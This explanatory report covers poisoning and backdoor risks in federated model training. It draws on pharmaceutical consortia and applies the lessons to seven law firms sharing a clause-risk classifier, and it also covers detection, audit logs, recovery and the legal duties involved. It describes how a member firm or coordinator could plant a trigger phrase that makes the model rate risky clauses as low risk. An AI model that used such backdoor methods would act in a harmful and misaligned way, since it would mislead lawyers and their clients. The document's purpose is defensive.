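AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson founded a project to train a shared model of how proteins and small molecules fit together. Apheris, the Berlin software company that runs the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, announced in *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025) that Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda had joined them. The five companies used the network to fine-tune an existing model, OpenFold3, on 20,167 private structures.

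Most of the work described in Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* came before training. The companies agreed on a data format, quality thresholds, and a way to separate test structures from training structures. Each company then checked its own data against this standard, because nobody else could look at the data.

A company could enter a training cycle only once its computers, software and security approvals were ready; otherwise it waited for the next one. The rounds were synchronous, so no company moved on until all five updates had arrived. Apheris chose this mainly to give every company an equal part in the model, including those with slower computers, but it means everyone waits for the slowest participant. A delay of 24 seconds per round adds up to 40 minutes over 100 rounds, and this run used 80 high-end graphics processors for nearly a month.

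The results come from 1,056 structures that the companies held out of training. Apheris' *Insights into the unknown federated data diversity analysis on molecular data* gives these figures:

| Share of held-out structures | Before federated training | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality prediction of where protein and molecule meet | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| Molecule placed correctly | 28.9% | 46.8% |

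The improvement is roughly 174 more structures on the first measure and 189 on the second, too many to attribute to chance. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the shared model also did better than any model fine-tuned on a single company's data.

All these figures come from the operator, which sells the platform. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* independently reported the partnership, but before the results came out. The Russian business magazine Инк notes that the work has not passed peer review and that outside researchers can't freely test the model.

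No public account of the project seems to describe a test against deliberate poisoning. Apheris calls its models "attack-tested", but those attacks try to extract confidential data from a finished model. Local validation wouldn't stop a saboteur, because a company that falsified its structures would also be the one checking them.

The network's next project may make bad data harder to recognise. Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind* describes four companies combining several kinds of measurement without first converting them by hand to a common standard. Updates from honest companies will presumably differ more as a result.

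### Ten companies in MELLODDY

MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022, involved ten companies: Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Servier. They trained a model to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests, using more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules.

The companies shared only the main body of the network. Each kept its own output layer, which turns the network's calculations into predictions for particular tests, so rivals couldn't see what that company was testing for. Secure aggregation hid the individual updates. A shared ledger recorded operations on the platform so that companies could trace how it used their data, and outside specialists reportedly audited the platform's security.

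These arrangements protected the companies' secrets, but an audit of the platform can't show that a company supplied honest measurements. MELLODDY doesn't seem to have published a poisoning test either.

Federated training improved predictions and extended them to a wider range of molecules. The gains were much larger for predictions of drug safety and of how the body absorbs and clears a drug. Adding more data kept improving the results, but by smaller amounts each time.

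### What law firms could copy

The seven firms could take over most of the preparation by adopting a written standard for clauses and labels, running a local check before training, and requiring each firm to be ready before it joins a cycle. These steps would catch many honest mistakes, including the misaligned spreadsheet column.

MELLODDY's private output layers would suit lawyers who disagree about labels. Lawyers in London and New York could each keep their own definition of an indemnity and still share the rest of the network. A saboteur couldn't pass on a "low risk" label directly, because each firm's labelling layer would stay in-house. The saboteur could still train the shared layers to treat a trigger phrase as boilerplate, and nobody seems to have tested how well that would work.

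Other parts of the drug companies' experience do not apply well to law firms. A protein structure comes from an experiment that another laboratory could in principle repeat, whereas a risk rating is partly a lawyer's opinion. Chemists also make and test promising molecules, which tends to expose false predictions, but a lawyer who relies on a low-risk rating may never read the clause. Finally, a drug company can decide how to use its own structures, but a law firm's files largely concern its clients' affairs, so the firm may not be free to decide alone.

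### Who should coordinate

A malicious coordinator can do more damage than a malicious firm. Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, a survey that has not been peer reviewed, write that a coordinator could change participants' weights, send different models to different participants, or help a participant plant a backdoor. There are four realistic candidates for coordinator, each with a conflict of interest.

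| Coordinator | Advantage | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | Has the engineers and the platform | Won't want to accuse a large customer or blame its own software |
| Legal publisher | Owns labelled legal texts that could serve as a test | May sell a competing product |
| Professional body or regulator | Knows the profession and doesn't compete for clients | May represent the accused firm or have to discipline it |
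| Company owned by the seven firms | Has no other business | Its directors work for the accused firm's rivals |

Apheris, a vendor, bases its claim to neutrality on having no drug programmes of its own. A legal software company could likewise promise not to practise law. That would remove one conflict of interest, but the vendor would still want to keep its customers and might want to sell the finished model to other firms. In AISB, contracts give the participating companies ownership of the model's weights, and the law firms should insist on the same terms.

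Software faults are another source of conflict, because an unscrupulous vendor could blame a participant for a problem in the vendor's own code. While preparing for the AISB training, Apheris found a memory leak in a package that NVIDIA's FLARE uses. The leak took up more of the coordinator's memory in every round until the operating system killed the process. Apheris traced the fault and published a fix.

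Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the best-known legal publishers, both sell AI tools to law firms. Either could build a good sealed test from its own collection, but neither has much reason to help the consortium's model succeed. If a regulator took on this role, firms might hesitate to report their own labelling mistakes to it because it can fine them.

The seven organisations would probably do best to divide the job. A jointly owned company could hold the rights and set the rules, a vendor could run the training rounds, and an independent investigator could keep the sealed test and receive the alarms. This costs more than hiring one vendor to do everything, and it may be excessive for a model that only names clauses.

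### What records can prove

Mohammed and colleagues argue that any response to poisoning needs evidence of who acted, what changed and when, in a form that somebody else can verify. For the seven firms, the useful records would be these:

| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Signed fingerprint of an update | The firm's key signed these exact numbers for this round | Who used the key |
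| Copy of the update | What the update did to the model, since anyone can repeat the tests | Whether the harm was deliberate |
| Fingerprint of the training folder | The firm hasn't changed its files since | Whether the labels were right, or whether the firm trained on that folder |
| Weights and rejections in each round | How the coordinator computed the shared model | Whether a rejection was fair |

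Apheris' *Data-driven AI at the forefront of research* advertises logs of who used which data, when and why. These logs would help show whether someone misused the platform, but they wouldn't cover edits somebody made to a spreadsheet before the data reached the platform.

The coordinator could also rewrite its own log. To guard against this, each entry can include a fingerprint of the entry before it. Changing the entry for round 9 changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the one stored in round 10, so the coordinator would have to rewrite every later entry too. If all seven firms keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, they can all detect the change. A blockchain combines this kind of log with a procedure for agreeing on new entries. Seven firms that know one another hardly need that procedure, since they can each sign the log at the end of a round.

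Carney, Dagher and colleagues (2025), in *FIDELIS*, use a blockchain to replace the coordinator as well as to keep records:

1. Each participant trains a detector, called a judge model, on a public dataset. The detector learns how gradients normally vary, from 45 summary figures per training run.
2. The participants test one another's detectors and cast encrypted votes, so nobody can see how the others voted. The detector with the most votes wins.
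3. Every participant runs every update through the winning detector and publishes a signed list of the updates it accepts.
4. The system averages the updates that more than half the participants accept.

The ledger provides proof of which updates a firm voted for, and the firm can't change its vote afterwards, but this doesn't show that the detector was right. If the detector wrongly flags a shipping specialist as a saboteur, all seven copies of the ledger will contain that error with valid signatures.

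Carney and colleagues tested FIDELIS on pictures of cats and dogs divided among 50, 100 or 150 participants. A quarter of the participants relabelled dogs as cats in 35% of their data. From the sixth pass through the data, the detector caught 95–100% of the malicious updates, but its F1 score was mostly between 70% and 75%. If the F1 score counts malicious updates as the positive cases, only 55–60% of the alarms were correct, and among 100 participants the system would have rejected roughly 18 honest ones along with the 25 attackers.

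The final model stayed above 98% accuracy with up to 35% of participants malicious. This is weaker evidence for the detector than it seems, because the model had learned to recognise images before the experiment, and the paper gives no result for the same attack without the detector.

FIDELIS also requires every participant to examine every update, so the seven firms would receive their rivals' updates and could try to reconstruct text from them. It would be safer to put only fingerprints on the shared ledger and leave encrypted copies of the updates with the investigator.

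### Tracing a firm when updates are secret

Secure aggregation can make it impossible to identify who sent a poisoned update, even when an investigator knows that the total is wrong and has a valid signature for every update. A signature on a masked update proves that the firm sent particular random-looking values, but not what the update contained before it was masked.

In the earlier example, firms A, B and C had updates of 2, 5 and 3, and B sent 4 after adding masks of −4 and +3. If A and C later reveal the masks they shared with B, the investigator can subtract them from 4 and recover B's update of 5. This works only if the firms kept the masks, B added no private mask, and A and C tell the truth. The firms could commit to their masks before each round so that none of them could lie about the masks later.

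The investigator could instead repeat the round without B, but that also reveals B's update. The three updates add up to 10, and without B the total is 5, so anyone who sees both totals can calculate that B's update was 5. The consortium should therefore treat such a rerun as disclosing the firm's update and let only the investigator see the result.

### After an alarm

Suppose an honest firm discovers in round 18 that the model rates change-of-control clauses as low risk whenever they contain a certain phrase. The coordinator should first stop all routine deletion and preserve the signed updates, the shared model from every round, and the test results. The firms should preserve their training folders too. If the coordinator orders all seven to do so, the order won't reveal to the culprit that it is suspected or to the others which firm to suspect.

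Next, the coordinator can run the same test clauses through all 18 saved models to find out when the problem began. If the ratings are correct up to round 5 and then gradually fall, the round-5 model is probably the last clean one.

If the evidence points to a particular firm, the coordinator excludes that firm's updates for a short, fixed period. The contract should state that this quarantine isn't a finding of fault, since a detector may raise more false alarms than correct ones. It should also state whether the firm can keep using the current model, which it may need for live client work.

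The investigator can then retrain from round 5 without the suspect. For a fair comparison, it should also retrain without each of the other six firms in turn. If the false ratings disappear only when the suspect is left out, its updates very probably caused them. If they remain in all seven reruns, two firms may have the same bad template, or the coordinator's software may be at fault. Training varies from run to run, so a small difference means little unless it recurs when the runs are repeated.

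None of this shows intent. The firm should see the evidence against it and have time to consult its own expert and reply in writing. It could also repeat the training while the investigator watches, starting from the same shared model and using the training folder that matches the recorded fingerprint. If the result is very different from the update the firm sent, somebody changed either the update or the training method. If the result is the same, the investigator can look at the labels. A batch of 300 clauses that one person relabelled the night before round 6 would suggest deliberate poisoning more strongly than labels based on a filing guide that the firm has followed since 2019.

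Sabotage will often be impossible to prove, so the contract should include duties whose breach is easy to establish. A firm that deletes its training folder or refuses to repeat a round has broken the contract, whatever its motive. A hearing is still necessary even with the payments that researchers have designed to deter dishonesty, because these can charge an honest specialist as much as a saboteur.

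The firms also need to agree in advance who decides whether to expel a firm. Neither the accused firm nor its competitors would be fair judges, so an arbitrator could decide instead. Arbitration would also keep the dispute private, which all seven firms would probably want.

### Removing the damage

Subtracting the bad firm's old updates from the shared model doesn't work, because the other firms' later updates were responses to them. Suppose a parameter starts at 0, six firms want it to stay there, and a saboteur wants it at 7. In each round, every firm sends an update that would move the parameter halfway to its preferred value.

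In round 1, the six honest firms send 0 and the saboteur sends 3.5, so the average moves the parameter to 0.5. In round 2, the honest firms each send −0.25 to bring it back, but the saboteur sends 3.25 and the parameter moves to 0.75. The saboteur has contributed 3.5/7 + 3.25/7, or about 0.96. Subtracting this from 0.75 leaves about −0.21 instead of 0, because the honest firms' corrections are still in the model.

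Restoring the round-5 model avoids this problem if that model is clean. The six remaining firms then repeat the later rounds. They lose the excluded firm's honest contributions to those rounds, so if that firm was the only shipping specialist, the new model may be worse at shipping clauses.

Machine unlearning tries to remove a participant's influence without retraining the model from scratch. *FedEraser* (2021) uses short bursts of new training to correct the direction of the other participants' stored updates, and reports that this is about four times as fast as full retraining. *FedRecover* (2023), designed for recovery after poisoning, estimates most of the updates that the remaining participants would have sent and collects real ones only in some rounds. Both methods need individual updates, so they don't work with ordinary secure aggregation.

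Unlearning makes more sense for a month-long run on 80 graphics processors than for the clause model, which the firms could probably retrain within a day. Full retraining also lets the firms give a clearer answer to a client who asks whether any of the sabotage is left. However, if the firms have used up their privacy budgets, they may have to keep the restored model.

### Telling the people who relied on the model

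A clean model doesn't correct advice that a firm has already given. Each firm therefore needs a record of which model version it used on which matter. The firm can then run the clean model over the same contracts and have a lawyer read every clause whose rating rises from low to high. In the earlier acquisition example, that might mean reading 30 clauses instead of 2,000 contracts.

Professional rules may then require the firm to tell its client. In the United States, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481 (2018) says a lawyer must inform a current client of a material error. An error is material if it is reasonably likely to harm the client, or serious enough that a client might reasonably consider changing lawyers. In England and Wales, the codes of the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) require solicitors and firms to be open with clients when things go wrong, and to put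 matters right if they can. These duties apply even if a rival's sabotage caused the error.

The other six firms may also have to report the suspect. Under the SRA's code, solicitors must promptly report facts that they reasonably believe could amount to a serious breach by another regulated person. A confidentiality clause in the consortium's contract shouldn't forbid such reports.

### Client confidentiality

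The main American guidance is the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), on generative AI. It interprets Model Rule 1.6, which protects all information relating to a client's representation. Each state's highest court generally sets the binding rules, but most states follow the ABA's Model Rules closely.

The opinion says a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting such information into a self-learning tool whose output might reveal it to others. The lawyer has to explain why the firm wants to use the tool, what information it would expose, how others might use that information against the client, and what the client stands to gain, so a standard sentence in an engagement letter isn't enough. The opinion applies this even to a tool that only one firm uses, because information about one client might reach lawyers who act for another.

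The opinion doesn't discuss federated learning, and a clause classifier that returns only a label isn't generative AI. The official comment on Rule 1.6 extends the duty to disclosures that could reasonably lead a third person to protected information, which weakens the argument that a firm discloses nothing because it sends only numbers. Researchers have rebuilt words and some personal details from updates, so a firm that sends unprotected updates to competitors without consent would be taking a serious risk. Secure aggregation and differential privacy strengthen the firm's position, though no published ruling seems to set how much protection is enough.

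Paragraph 6.3 of the SRA's codes requires a firm to keep the affairs of current and former clients confidential unless the law requires or permits disclosure or the client consents. The duty to former clients matters because a training folder may go back 20 years, and some of those clients will have merged or dissolved.

A client's consent to training may not cover an investigation. Letting a neutral expert open the training folder is another disclosure, and it may put legal privilege at risk. The firms should either ask clients for both permissions at the start or build the training set from clauses that an investigator could safely read.

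### Information that competitors may exchange

Competition law limits what rivals may learn about each other, even through a third party. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors cover exchanges of both raw data and processed information, including indirect exchanges, for example through a software supplier. In *Banco BPN* (July 2024), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that exchanging confidential information about future intentions, such as planned price changes, can be unlawful even without proof that it affected the market. The United Kingdom applies similar rules under its Competition Act.

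In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies used to rely on "safety zones" for some information exchanges, for instance where a third party collected the data and it was more than three months old. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew those policies in 2023, then withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The consortium therefore can't treat either as a safe harbour.

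The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is the closest example involving a shared model. The department objected to RealPage using competing landlords' private data. The settlement it proposed in November 2025 would let RealPage train its models on private data only if the data was at least 12 months old.

A model that labels clauses in clients' leases poses much less risk, because a lease reveals little about what a law firm will charge. The firms should keep their own fee quotes, engagement letters and staffing plans out of the training data. Monitoring reports could also reveal where a firm is expanding, so members should receive figures for the consortium as a whole, and only the investigator should see figures for individual firms.

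Expelling a firm can itself raise a competition problem if firms come to need the model to compete. Written admission criteria and an independent decision would make the expulsion easier to defend.

### When the EU AI Act applies

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning and model poisoning. The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The consortium's provider would probably be the jointly owned company.

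The Act defines model poisoning as manipulating pre-trained components used in training, such as a language model that the firms download, which is narrower than the definition machine-learning researchers use. A false update from a member doesn't fit the Act's definition neatly, although relabelled clauses are clearly data poisoning. Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", and a consortium member is neither unauthorised nor obviously a third party. But the article's general requirement of robustness would still apply, so a provider would be unwise to ignore attacks by members.

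Most law firm software isn't high-risk under the Act. Point 8(a) of Annex III covers AI systems intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and the law or apply the law to a specific set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, which the recitals limit to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. The recitals exclude purely administrative tasks such as anonymising judgments. A separate entry covers systems that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases.

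A listed system is not high-risk under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A provider relying on this exception must document its assessment, and the exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, including those for courts and arbitrators.

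The seven firms' model would fall outside Annex III as long as they intend it only for advising clients. But partners at commercial firms also sit as arbitrators, and one might want to use the model to help interpret a disputed clause. The consortium would have to exclude that use in its terms or prepare to meet the high-risk requirements.
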